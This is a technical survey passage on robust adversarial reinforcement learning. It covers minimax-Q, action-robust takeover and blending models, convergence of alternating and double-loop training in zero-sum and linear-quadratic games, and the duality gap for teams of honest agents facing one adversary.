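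Littman tested the algorithm on a small version of soccer. Two players move on a 4-by-5 grid, and the one with the ball tries to carry it into a goal. A player that tries to enter the other's square loses the ball. A defender can block any deterministic attack indefinitely, so an attacker has to randomise, for instance between standing still and stepping sideways.

Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with Q-learning, each for a million steps. For each algorithm, one policy trained against a random opponent and the other against a second learner of the same kind. He then froze each policy and measured how often it won against a random player, a hand-written player, and a challenger trained by Q-learning to beat it.

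| Algorithm | Training opponent | Wins against random player | Wins against hand-written player | Wins against challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The Q-learner that trained against another Q-learner had the best record against both fixed opponents, yet it never scored against its challenger. Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and a persistent opponent can always find a perfect defence against them. Littman found that the Q-learner did well against the hand-written player because, by luck, it had learned a defence that worked perfectly against that one opponent.

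The minimax-Q policies should have won half their games against any challenger, because the game is symmetric, but they had clearly not converged after a million steps. In practice, the training opponent determines which states the learner visits, although in theory it shouldn't affect the final minimax-Q policy. Littman later acknowledged that an uncooperative opponent can confine the learner to a small part of the game, and the learner may then play extremely poorly in the rest.

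Other researchers questioned whether an agent needs a randomised policy if it can keep learning after training, since it could adapt whenever an opponent began to exploit it. Littman answers that designers reasonably want a finished policy that works without further learning. Robust adversarial training also aims to produce such a policy.

### Taking over an action, or blending with it

The adversary in Shapley's theorem can have any finite set of actions. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) studies two games in which the adversary interferes with the protagonist's actions. In both games, a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 sets the adversary's strength (unrelated to the percentile in CVaR).

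In the takeover model, the protagonist's action reaches the motors with probability $1-\alpha$, and the adversary's replaces it with probability $\alpha$, independently at each step. Write $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$ for the worth of carrying out action $a$. Shapley's operator becomes

$$(Tv)(s) = (1-\alpha) \max_{a} Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_{b} Q(s,b).$$

The protagonist's choice appears only in the first term and the adversary's only in the second, so each player's best action at this step does not depend on what the other does. The takeover model therefore has a deterministic optimal policy, and its maximin and minimax values are equal even without randomisation.

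The optimal policy still differs from the one for the undisturbed task, because $v$ includes the effect of future takeovers. Suppose a robot can cross a yard along a narrow ledge or by a longer path. It chooses its present action as if it were certain to stay in control, but the value of standing on the ledge includes the chance that the adversary will make it step off. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the robot takes the longer path.

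In the blending model, the actions are continuous and the machine always carries out $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha b$, a weighted average of the two players' choices. Tessler and colleagues show with a one-state example that the protagonist may then need to randomise. Let the actions range from $-1$ to $1$, and let the reward be the square of the action carried out. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a protagonist that always plays 1 faces an adversary that plays $-1$, and earns $(0.9 - 0.1)^2 = 0.64$ per step. No other deterministic choice guarantees more. If the protagonist instead plays 1 or $-1$ with equal probability, its expected reward against any $b$ is

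$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0.1b)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.9 + 0.1b)^2 = 0.81 + 0.01b^2,$$

which is at least 0.81. The adversary wants to push against the protagonist's action, and it can't do so reliably if it doesn't know the direction.

The models differ because the square of a weighted average contains a product of $a$ and $b$, which makes the adversary's best choice depend on the protagonist's. The takeover model has no such product because only one of the two actions reaches the machine. If rewards and transition probabilities were linear in the action, the blending model would have no product either, and the two models would be identical.

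Tessler and colleagues associate takeovers with abrupt events, such as a shove to the robot, and blending with steady forces, such as extra mass. Their algorithm for the takeover model alternates between the two players, much as robust adversarial training does, but has a convergence proof. Each round computes the protagonist's optimal policy against the current adversary, then moves the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its best one-step choice. Each round multiplies the error by at most $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$, which is 0.9 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\eta = 1$, or 0.99 for $\eta = 0.1$. The proof assumes exact computation, including a complete solution of the protagonist's problem in every round. For the blending model, the adversary's step is itself a minimax problem and much harder to solve.

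The simple structure of the takeover model also makes learning efficient. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) considers finite problems with $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps. Its algorithm simulates the takeovers during training. It chooses the protagonist's actions using an optimistic estimate of the values and the adversary's using a pessimistic one. The difference between the two estimates bounds how far the current policy is from optimal.

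For small $\varepsilon$, the algorithm finds a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best robust value after about $SAH^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do better, because ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case $\alpha = 0$ and already needs that many. The algorithms for general zero-sum Markov games that Liu and colleagues use for comparison need either $A$ or $H^2$ times as many episodes. With 10 actions and 100 steps, these factors are 10 and 10,000.

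### Robust Markov decision processes

An older way to model uncertainty has no second player with actions of its own. A robust Markov decision process specifies a set $\mathcal{P}$ of possible transition probabilities, and the agent maximises its reward under the worst member of the set:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

The opponent that picks $P$ is conventionally called nature. For a delivery vehicle, the set could contain the dynamics at every mass from empty to fully loaded.

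Tessler and colleagues prove that the takeover model is a special case of a robust Markov decision process. Its uncertainty set contains every mixture of the true transition probabilities, with weight $1-\alpha$, and those that an adversarial policy would produce, with weight $\alpha$. The rewards vary in the same way. A designer therefore only has to choose $\alpha$ instead of listing uncertain masses and friction coefficients. However, the set contains only the errors that some wrong action could cause.

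This set is rectangular, which means that nature can choose separately in each state. This makes it possible to solve the problem one state at a time, as Shapley's operator does. A rectangular set can also be too pessimistic. For example, it lets a vehicle be light on one street and heavy on the next, although a real vehicle's mass is the same everywhere. Neither the trajectory-wide budget of Chow and colleagues nor a takeover that lasts for a whole episode fits a rectangular set over the original states, because both link nature's choices.

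The agent may need to randomise only if nature must choose without seeing the agent's action. The same was true of an attacker inside a team.

### What the theorem uses

Discounting and finiteness keep the proof simple, and other conditions can often replace them. The theorem depends more fundamentally on four properties of the game:

- There are two players, so one decision-maker chooses everything on the defending side.
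- Each player can randomise over all its actions in any way it likes. The equality of maximin and minimax in each matrix game requires this. Teammates that randomise independently lack this freedom, so two defenders in the coin game may not be able to guarantee what one can.
- Both players observe the same state. If one of them had private information, its past actions could reveal something about it, and the current state would no longer sum up everything that matters for the future.
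- The rewards are exactly opposed, so each matrix entry is a single number that one player raises and the other lowers. Without this, a stationary equilibrium still exists: Fink extended that part of the result to many players with arbitrary rewards, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts. But different equilibria can then give a player different rewards, so the game need not have a single value.

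The theorem does not require a limit on the adversary's strength. If the adversary in the coin game could cancel any match, the game would still have a value, but it would be 0. Bounding the disturbance keeps the value high enough to be useful. The theorem also gives no guarantee against disturbances outside the adversary's set of actions.

### Continuous actions and neural networks

Joint torques are continuous, so the matrix for each state would have infinitely many rows and columns. Tessler and colleagues prove that the value still exists, and that the operator still contracts by $\gamma$, if the number of states is finite, the action sets are closed and bounded, and rewards and transitions vary continuously with the actions. But the problem at each state is no longer a finite linear program, and an optimal policy may be a complicated distribution over infinitely many actions. A real robot's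 joint angles and speeds are also continuous, so a table can't hold a value for every state.

When the policies are neural networks, the maximin and minimax values may not even be equal. The theorem applies when players can choose from all possible policies, but a network can represent only some of them, and averaging the parameters of two networks doesn't generally produce a policy that alternates between their behaviours. In the squared-reward example, if both players' networks output a single action, the protagonist gets 0.64 when it commits first and 0.81 when the adversary does, a duality gap of 0.17 per step.

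Tessler and colleagues trained deterministic networks of this kind for both models, using a method they describe as a heuristic. They chose $\alpha = 0.1$ by tuning on the one-legged Hopper. On most of the other simulated robots, both models produced better policies than ordinary training did, with and without disturbances. The takeover model did worse than ordinary training on the inverted pendulum, possibly because the adversary was too strong for that task or because the settings chosen for Hopper didn't suit it.

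Tessler and colleagues also checked whether the order of commitment matters in practice. They usually updated the protagonist several times for each adversary update. Reversing the ratio should make no difference in the takeover model, where the maximin and minimax values are equal, but the resulting policies were worse. The protagonist received fewer updates in the reversed runs, and they suggest that the stronger adversary may also have driven training towards a poor solution more quickly, but the experiment does not separate these explanations.

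## Whether adversarial training converges

Shapley's theorem guarantees that a finite zero-sum Markov game has a value, and value iteration computes it when the transition probabilities are known. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) instead improves each policy in small steps against the opponent's current policy, and these steps may never reach an equilibrium even when one exists.

### A game of two numbers

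The standard example is the game $f(x,y) = xy$, in which the protagonist picks $x$ to make the product large and the adversary picks $y$ to make it small. The equilibrium is $x = y = 0$, because when either number is zero, changing the other leaves the product at zero. The coin game from the previous section has the same form. If the protagonist chooses heads with probability $\tfrac12 + x$ and the adversary with probability $\tfrac12 + y$, the expected reward of one round is $\tfrac12 + 2xy$.

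The slope of $xy$ is $y$ in the protagonist's direction and $x$ in the adversary's. If both players take gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, then

$$x' = x + \eta y, \qquad y' = y - \eta x, \qquad x'^2 + y'^2 = (1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.5%, at every step. The players spiral outwards, and each full turn of 63 steps leaves them 37% further out. A smaller step size slows the spiral but can't reverse it.

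RARL updates the players in turns, so the adversary reacts to the new $x$ and its step becomes $y' = y - \eta x'$. The quantity $x^2 + y^2 + \eta xy$ then stays constant, so the players move around an ellipse. If they start at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ with $\eta = 0.1$, their distance from the equilibrium stays between 0.97 and 1.03. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) proves that alternating steps in this game neither diverge nor converge, but that the average of all the points visited approaches the equilibrium at a rate of $1/t$. After 1,000 steps, this average is within about 0.02 of the equilibrium, while the current point is about as far away as at the start. *On the $O(1/T)$ Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) proves a $1/T$ rate for a wider class of games whose payoff is linear in each player's choice. That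 rate can't apply to the current policies either, because the coin game belongs to this class and its current policies don't converge.

Longer phases make matters worse because, while $y$ is frozen, $N$ steps of size $\eta$ add up to one step of size $N\eta$. *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) shows that the iterates of alternating updates stay bounded if the steps are small enough, and for $f = xy$ the combined step must be less than 2. With $\eta = 0.1$ and 25 updates per phase, the combined step is 2.5, and the distance from the equilibrium soon quadruples every round. In the coin game, probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so both players end up jumping between always heads and always tails, and neither policy guarantees the protagonist anything.

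One remedy is the extragradient method. Each player takes a trial step, computes the gradient at the trial point, and applies that gradient from the original point:

$$x' = x + \eta(y - \eta x), \qquad y' = y - \eta(x + \eta y).$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the distance now shrinks by about 0.5% per step. We would get the same extra terms by giving the players small penalties of $\eta x^2/2$ and $\eta y^2/2$. Adding a penalty on purpose is called regularisation, and several of the methods below rely on it. In most games, a penalty also moves the equilibrium, so a method has to remove the penalty gradually to reach the original one.

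### A linear system that training destabilises

Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL on linear systems with quadratic costs. The state $x_t$ changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + C w_t,$$

where $u_t$ is the protagonist's control and $w_t$ is the adversary's disturbance. Each step costs the protagonist

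$$x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t - w_t^\top R_w w_t,$$

and the adversary tries to maximise the total. This is the H-infinity game in discrete time, with $R_w$ as the price of disturbance. Both policies are linear, $u_t = -Kx_t$ and $w_t = -Lx_t$, so training only has to adjust the matrices $K$ and $L$. The state then follows $x_{t+1} = (A - BK - CL)x_t$. It dies out if every eigenvalue of that matrix has absolute value below 1, in which case the pair $(K,L)$ stabilises the system. If the state doesn't die out, the total cost may be undefined, and training has nothing left to optimise.

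Under standard assumptions, the game has an equilibrium $(K^*, L^*)$, and $K^*$ minimises the worst-case cost even if the disturbance is a nonlinear function of the state. Zhang, Hu and Başar give the players exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain a failure.

Their main example has a one-dimensional state, with $A = 2.7$, $B = -0.45$, $C = -0.15$, $Q = R_u = 1$ and $R_w = 2.0736$. Each step multiplies the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$. At the equilibrium, $K^* \approx -5.50$ and $L^* \approx 0.88$, so the multiplier is about 0.36.

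Suppose training starts from $K = -4.6$ and $L = 0$. The multiplier is 0.63, so the system is stable. But when the adversary improves $L$ with $K$ frozen, it drives the system into instability, even with a step size of $10^{-10}$. With $L \approx 2.47$, the adversary can hold the multiplier at 1, so the state never shrinks. The protagonist's penalty at each step is then $(1 + 4.6^2)x^2 \approx 22.2x^2$, while the adversary's is only $2.0736 \times 2.47^2 x^2 \approx 12.6x^2$. The adversary therefore has a net gain at every step forever, so its best-response problem has no finite solution.

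A starting policy therefore has to do more than stabilise the undisturbed system. Zhang, Hu and Başar require it to be robustly stabilising. This is the earlier H-infinity bound in discrete time, with a gain below 1: if the system starts at rest, then for some $\delta > 0$ and every disturbance of finite total size,

$$\sum_t \left(x_t^\top Q x_t + u_t^\top R_u u_t\right) \le (1-\delta) \sum_t w_t^\top R_w w_t.$$

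The adversary's penalty must always exceed its gain. In the example, every $K$ between $-8.22$ and $-3.78$ stabilises the undisturbed system, but only those between about $-6.66$ and $-4.95$ are robustly stabilising.

Plain alternation can fail even from a robustly stabilising start. In a second run, Zhang, Hu and Başar started from $K = -6.6$ and gave each player 100 updates per phase. The adversary settled at $L \approx -2.56$, as it should, but when the protagonist then trained against this frozen adversary, its updates moved towards instability. This happens because the adversary's penalty, here $13.6x^2$ per step, is subtracted from the protagonist's. If the protagonist weakens its control to $K \approx -2.92$, the multiplier reaches 1 and its own penalty is only about $9.5x^2$. The net penalty is then negative, so the protagonist does better by keeping the state large while the adversary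 stays frozen.

This second failure depends on the penalty for disturbance. Pinto and colleagues' version of RARL limits the force instead of penalizing it, so their protagonist couldn't benefit in this way. A limited force also can't make the state of a stable linear system grow without bound, although it can knock over a walking robot. The example proves that alternation can fail in a very simple game, but not that the same failure occurred in Pinto and colleagues' experiments.

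### Solving for the adversary first

Zhang, Hu and Başar's solution is a double loop:

1. Start from a robustly stabilising $K_0$.
2. In the inner loop, reset $L$ to 0 and train the adversary until it reaches its best response $L(K_n)$.
3. In the outer loop, take a single step for the protagonist,
$$K_{n+1} = K_n - \eta\, \nabla_K \mathcal{C}(K_n, L(K_n))\, \Sigma^{-1},$$
and return to step 2.

Here $\mathcal{C}$ is the expected total cost, and $\Sigma$, which rescales the gradient, is the expected sum of $x_t x_t^\top$ along a trajectory. The adversary stays up to date because it retrains after every protagonist update.

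If $\eta$ is below a bound that depends on $K_0$, every $K_n$ is robustly stabilising and the sequence converges to $K^*$ at a rate of $1/N$ in the number of outer steps $N$. The inner loop converges faster, with its error shrinking by a constant factor per update. In the example, with the largest permitted step size, the protagonist moves from $-6.6$ to about $-5.78$ and then to $-5.66$, converging towards $-5.50$.

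The proof doesn't cover versions that need less computation, but Zhang, Hu and Başar tried several in simulation. One update per player per round and simultaneous updates with equal step sizes both worked well from robustly stabilising starts. The penalties on control and disturbance probably help here, since they act like the penalties that turn the spiral inwards in the game $xy$. Some runs with several adversary updates per round failed despite a robustly stabilising start.

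Finding $K_0$ is difficult. Zhang, Hu and Başar start from any stabilising policy and reduce the H-infinity gain by gradient descent until it is below 1. This fixed the run that started from $K = -4.6$, and alternating single updates then converged quickly. The procedure requires computing the gain or estimating it from data.

One of the four referees in the published 2020 NeurIPS reviews objected that the condition mainly makes a critical term in the analysis easy to handle. The referee wanted assumptions on $A$, $B$ and $C$ instead, noted that the paper doesn't rigorously prove the condition necessary, and was still dissatisfied with the explanation after the rebuttal. Zhang, Hu and Başar describe the condition as almost necessary for the adversary's best response to exist. The run from $-4.6$ supports their view for the double loop, because the inner loop has nothing to converge to. Other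 update rules sometimes succeed without the condition.

The objection also matters because a robustly stabilising $K_0$ already comes with an H-infinity guarantee, and the method that finds it uses no adversary. The double loop then lowers the worst-case cost and preserves the robustness, but doesn't create it. Another referee asked whether classical robust control could produce the policies directly, since the system matrices are known. A third pointed out that the analysis assumes a controller that observes the whole state, which the separate controllers of a team usually can't do.

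The earlier paper *Policy Optimization Provably Converges to Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Linear Quadratic Games* (Zhang, Yang and Başar, 2019) swaps the players between the inner and outer loops. It begins by showing that, under mild conditions, any stabilising pair $(K, L)$ at which both gradients vanish is the Nash equilibrium. The cost isn't convex in $K$ or concave in $L$, so without this property gradient methods could stop at a poor solution.

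The algorithm solves for the protagonist's best response in the inner loop and takes one step for the adversary in the outer loop. After each outer step, it moves $L$ back into a set where $Q - L^\top R_w L$ is positive definite, so the protagonist's penalty for a large state always exceeds the adversary's penalty. This keeps the protagonist from benefiting from instability. The average squared size of the outer steps, suitably scaled, falls at a rate of $1/t$, and close to the equilibrium the error shrinks by a constant factor per step.

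The restriction on $L$ can exclude the equilibrium. In the one-dimensional example above, $Q - R_w (L^*)^2 \approx 1 - 1.62$ is negative, so this algorithm cannot reach $L^*$. Its intermediate policies are also best responses to particular adversaries, with no guarantee against others. The double loop is preferable when training might have to stop early, because its protagonist is robust after every outer step.

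### Two learning rates in finite games

*Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) proves that in finite games both players can learn at the same time without an inner loop, provided that one learns much more slowly. Each player runs REINFORCE with some random exploration and observes the state, its own actions and its rewards, but not the opponent's actions. The game must end with probability at least $\zeta > 0$ at every step.

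The fast player has time to come close to a best response before the slow player changes much, so the slow player effectively improves its worst-case value. Let the protagonist be the slow player, with policy $\mu_i$ in episode $i$, and let $V^*$ be the value of the game. To reach an accuracy of $\varepsilon$, the protagonist's step size is proportional to $\varepsilon^{10.5}$ and the adversary's to $\varepsilon^{6}$. The theorem then guarantees that

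$$V^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\nu} V(\mu_i,\nu)\right] \le \varepsilon$$

after a number of episodes $N$ that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\zeta$, the numbers of states and actions, and a coefficient for how hard the relevant states are to reach. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and ignoring constants, the protagonist's step size is about 30,000 times smaller than the adversary's. Daskalakis and colleagues made no attempt to optimise these exponents.

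The guarantee bounds the average error of the protagonist's $N$ policies. A policy picked from them at random therefore has an expected error of at most $\varepsilon$, but the last policy could have a larger error. This is still much better than what alternating steps achieve in the game $xy$, where every policy has a large error and only their average is good. Averaging the policies would be of little use in a Markov game, because its value is not convex in the policies in the way that averaging requires.

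The guarantee also doesn't cover the fast player, which here is the adversary. In the coin game, a slow protagonist stays close to a fair coin while the adversary switches between heads and tails, depending on which side the protagonist slightly favours. To get a good adversary too, we have to run the algorithm again with the roles reversed.

Tessler and colleagues got better policies when the protagonist received more updates than the adversary. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which allows as many episodes as the slow player needs and gives little guidance on how to divide a fixed training budget.

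Daskalakis and colleagues left open whether the last policies of such independent learners can converge. Later algorithms achieve this, the fastest so far being the one in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026). Each player adds a penalty that keeps action probabilities away from zero. The players hold their value estimates fixed until they have visited every state at least once, then correct the estimates by a limited amount and reduce the penalty. They reduce the penalty more slowly if the estimates are lagging.

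With high probability, the sum of what the two players could gain by deviating from their current policies falls as $t^{-1/4}$ at every step $t$, up to logarithmic factors. Halving this sum takes about 16 times as many steps, compared with more than 500 times for the best earlier method with a guarantee at every step. Still, with two actions per player and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound guarantees a sum of 1% of the largest possible reward only after more than $10^{20}$ steps, even ignoring its hidden constants.

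The result also assumes that the players reach every state from every other within a bounded expected time, whatever policies they follow. A walking robot violates this assumption, because a policy that stands still never visits the states of a running gait.

### Deep networks

None of these theorems covers two neural networks trained on a simulated robot. Work in that setting tries to make training steadier and judges success by the rewards. In *UACER*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the instability to each player's learning problem changing as the other player learns, which makes the critics' value estimates unreliable. They train several critics for each player and combine their estimates, optimistically at first to encourage exploration and more cautiously later. On simulated robots, they report better and more stable results than earlier methods.

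The same group's newer method, RACER, which scored highest in the retrained-adversary test described earlier, addresses two further problems. Wu and colleagues (2026) observed that a plain RARL adversary keeps a walking robot on or near the ground for much of its training, where it learns little about walking. They therefore change the adversary's reward from $-r$ to

$$r_{\text{adv}} = -\left(r + R(s)\right),$$

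where $R(s) \ge 0$ measures how close the robot is to failure. For the walker, one component is the amount by which its torso is lower than 1.2. The adversary now loses reward when the robot is about to fall, so it has a reason to ease off. On a running task for the walker, this gave higher and less variable rewards than an adversary that ignored risk, while an adversary that pushed harder in risky states severely destabilised training.

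With this change, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the two rewards add up to $-R(s)$. So Shapley's theorem doesn't apply, and a policy that is optimal against this adversary may not be a maximin policy for the original task.

The other problem lies in soft actor-critic, the underlying learning algorithm. It trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, $q_0$ and $q_1$, to avoid overestimating values. When an adversary makes the critics disagree strongly, the lower estimate can be far too low. Wu and colleagues add a penalty to the critics' training loss:

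$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4(S+\delta)}\right],$$

where $S$ is the average size of the estimates and $\delta$ is a small constant. They call this approximately scale-invariant, but doubling all rewards would roughly double the penalty and quadruple the rest of the loss, so the best $\lambda$ may still depend on the task.

Wu and colleagues tested different values of $\lambda$ on four tasks, with five random seeds each and no adversary during the tests. The scores are average rewards over a range of masses, friction coefficients and similar properties.

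| $\lambda$ | Walker-Run | Hopper-Stand | Cheetah-Run | Cartpole-Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 214 ± 48 | 93 ± 131 | 233 ± 35 | 295 ± 28 |
| 0.00001 | 239 ± 55 | 67 ± 63 | 232 ± 33 | 294 ± 23 |
| 0.0001 | 264 ± 46 | 132 ± 144 | 241 ± 21 | 301 ± 36 |
| 0.001 | 205 ± 56 | 88 ± 58 | 221 ± 21 | 285 ± 16 |
| 0.01 | 216 ± 49 | 122 ± 34 | 240 ± 26 | 298 ± 36 |

A penalty of 0.0001 works best and beats no penalty on all four tasks, but 0.001 is worse than no penalty on all four, and 0.01 is better again. There is no obvious reason for a real effect to rise, fall and rise again. With five seeds and standard deviations this large, much of the pattern could be chance.

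A reward curve can flatten because the adversary has become weaker, so steadier rewards aren't evidence of convergence to an equilibrium. The risk term is partly meant to weaken the adversary. Curricula that strengthen the adversary gradually raise the same issue.

### What each guarantee covers

| Method | Main assumptions | What converges |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating gradient steps on $xy$ (*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*) | Exact gradients, small steps | The average of all points visited, at rate $1/t$; the current point keeps circling |
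| Protagonist in the inner loop, linear-quadratic game (Zhang, Yang and Başar) | Known linear system, fully observed state, equilibrium inside the permitted set for $L$ | Both policies, to the Nash equilibrium; the $1/t$ rate is for the average squared size of the scaled outer steps |
| Adversary in the inner loop, linear-quadratic game (Zhang, Hu and Başar) | Exact gradients, fully observed state, robustly stabilising start | The protagonist's current policy, to $K^*$ at rate $1/N$; it is robustly stabilising throughout |
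| Policy gradient with two learning rates (Daskalakis and colleagues) | Finite game that always may end, exploration, learning rates agreed in advance | The average error of the slow player's policies, to within $\varepsilon$ |
| Regularised independent learning (Zhang) | Finite game, every state reachable under all policies | Both players' current policies, with a gap of order $t^{-1/4}$ |
| RARL with neural networks | None that would suffice for a proof | No guarantee |

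## Several honest agents against one known adversary

The convergence results so far all concern a single protagonist. Suppose instead that six robots carry a beam, an attacker controls one of them, and the other five know which one. The five honest robots share one reward, and the adversary receives the negative of that reward.

If a central controller sees the full state and steers all five honest robots, the game still has two players. Shapley's theorem, value iteration and minimax-Q still apply, with the honest robots' joint action in place of the protagonist's action, but the problem is much larger. If each honest robot and the adversary have ten actions, the matrix game at each state has a million entries, and each additional honest robot multiplies that number by ten.

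Such a controller also needs a private link to every honest robot at every time step. Without these links, each robot has to choose its own action, and the team may not be able to guarantee what the controller could.

### The coin game with two defenders

In the coin game, the adversary secretly chooses heads or tails, and the protagonist earns 1 for choosing the same side. In the team version, two defenders replace the protagonist, and the team earns 1 only if both match the adversary. No player sees another's choice before making their own. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) uses this team game to show that a team's maximin and minimax values can differ.

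Suppose the defenders commit first and choose heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$. They earn $pq$ on average if the adversary chooses heads and $(1-p)(1-q)$ if it chooses tails, so the maximin value is

$$\max_{p,q}\, \min\{\,pq,\ (1-p)(1-q)\,\} = \tfrac14.$$

The product of the two numbers in braces is $p(1-p) \cdot q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller number is at most 1/4. It equals 1/4 when both coins are fair ($p = q = 1/2$).

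If the adversary commits first to playing heads with probability $z$, both defenders choose the more likely side and earn $\max\{z, 1-z\}$. The adversary does best by setting $z = 1/2$, so the minimax value is 1/2. When the game repeats with a discount factor of 0.9, the maximin value is 2.5 and the minimax value is 5.

The defenders can close the gap with a shared secret coin. Before each round, both see the same fair coin flip, which is hidden from the adversary, and play the side that comes up. They then match the adversary with probability 1/2, whatever it does.

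When the adversary commits first, some deterministic joint policy is a best reply, and each defender can carry out its part without shared randomness. So whenever a team with full observation faces one adversary, the minimax value equals the value a central controller can guarantee. The duality gap is exactly what the team loses by randomising independently.

Farina distinguishes three levels of coordination:

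| Coordination between teammates | Guaranteed in the coin game | Maximin equals minimax? | Finding the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | Not in general | Very hard |
| A shared random signal, agreed before play | 1/2 | Yes | Sometimes hard |
| Private communication during play | 1/2 | Yes | Polynomial time |

Communication during play adds nothing in the coin game because the defenders have no private observations to report, but it can help further in other games.

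Teammates can share a signal without communicating during play. Farina suggests that they could agree to seed a random number generator from a common clock. But if the attacker captures a robot after the team has agreed on the generator, that robot can predict every coin flip. The honest robots then need a new secret, which takes at least one private exchange after they have identified the captured robot.

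### Why independent randomisation breaks the minimax theorem

The minimax theorem requires that the defending side can mix any two of its strategies. A central controller can play "both heads" half the time and "both tails" the other half. Independent defenders can't, because their joint probabilities always satisfy

$$\Pr(HH)\,\Pr(TT) = \Pr(HT)\,\Pr(TH),$$

as both sides equal $pq(1-p)(1-q)$. For the controller's mixture, the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0. The joint distributions available to the defenders therefore form a curved surface inside the set available to the controller. This surface isn't convex, since a straight line between two of its points can leave it.

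Averaging the defenders' individual probabilities doesn't help. Averaging "both heads" and "both tails" gives $p = q = 1/2$, which earns 1/4. The expected reward is linear in $p$ for fixed $q$ and in $q$ for fixed $p$, but not in the two together.

Part of Shapley's argument survives. Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the action probabilities of $n$ honest agents in state $s$, and define

$$(T_{\text{team}}v)(s) = \max_{x_1,\dots,x_n} \min_b\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s,a_1,\dots,a_n,b) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\right],$$

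where each $a_i$ is an independent draw from $x_i$ and $b$ is the adversary's action. This operator is still a contraction, because changing $v$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in every state changes the result by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$. Its fixed point is the team's maximin value. However, the same calculation with the adversary committing first may give a larger number. Each step of value iteration also has to solve a non-convex problem at every state instead of a linear program.

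### How large the gap can be

If $k$ defenders all have to match the adversary's coin, independent play guarantees only $2^{-k}$, which is 1/1024 for ten defenders, while a shared coin still guarantees 1/2.

No game with two actions per agent is worse in relative terms. Schulman and Vazirani (2019), in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games*, bound what they call the defensive gap, the loss a team suffers because its members can't use a joint source of randomness. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1, each of $k$ honest agents has $m$ actions, and a central controller can guarantee $v$, then their bound implies that independent agents can guarantee at least

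$$\frac{v}{m^{k-1}}.$$

*Team–maxmin equilibrium* (Basilico, Celli and colleagues, 2016) proves the same bound with a simple construction that starts from the controller's best random plan. One agent plays each of its actions with the same probability as in the plan, and every other agent randomises uniformly over the actions that the plan might give it. If the plan uses a joint action with probability $P$, the first agent plays its part with probability at least $P$, and each of the other $k-1$ agents plays its part with probability at least $1/m$. The joint action therefore occurs with probability at least $P/m^{k-1}$. Since no reward is negative, the guarantee shrinks by at most a factor of $m^{k-1}$.

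Schulman and Vazirani show that no such bound holds if every agent copies its own action frequencies from the plan. For example, suppose two defenders earn 1 for matching heads but only 1/9 for matching tails. The best shared plan plays "both heads" with probability 0.1 and "both tails" with probability 0.9, and guarantees 0.1. If each defender independently plays heads with probability 0.1, both choose heads only 1% of the time, so the guarantee falls to 0.01. The construction of Basilico and colleagues guarantees 0.05, consistent with the bound. The best independent policy is for each defender to play heads with probability 1/4, which guarantees 1/16.

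An attacker might also control several members of the team. If they coordinate secretly, they act as one adversary with a very large set of actions. If they too randomise independently, both sides have a defensive gap, and the duality gap is the sum of the two. With rewards between $-1$ and $1$, two actions per player and $k$ players on each side, Schulman and Vazirani prove that the largest possible duality gap is

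$$2\left(1 - 2^{1-k}\right).$$

The gap is 1 for teams of two and about 1.996 for teams of ten, and the maximum possible is 2. The example is another coin game. If both teams are unanimous, one team wins when the sides match and the other wins when they differ. If only one team is unanimous, it wins, and otherwise the game is a tie. The team that commits first has to be both unanimous and unpredictable, which is nearly impossible for a large team whose members flip independent coins.

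These are worst cases, and in some games the gap is zero. If the controller's best policy is deterministic, a team whose members all observe the full state can guarantee the same reward as the controller without shared randomness, because each agent can work out its own part. This holds when the attacker sees the planned joint action before acting, as in Sun and Wang's model, or when takeovers affect the whole team's action at once, as in the takeover model of Tessler and colleagues.

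### The team-maxmin equilibrium

If the honest agents can't share randomness, the best they can do is choose the independent policies with the highest guaranteed reward. Von Stengel and Koller (1997) proved in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria* that when a team faces one adversary, the adversary always has a policy that forms a Nash equilibrium with these policies, called a team-maxmin equilibrium.

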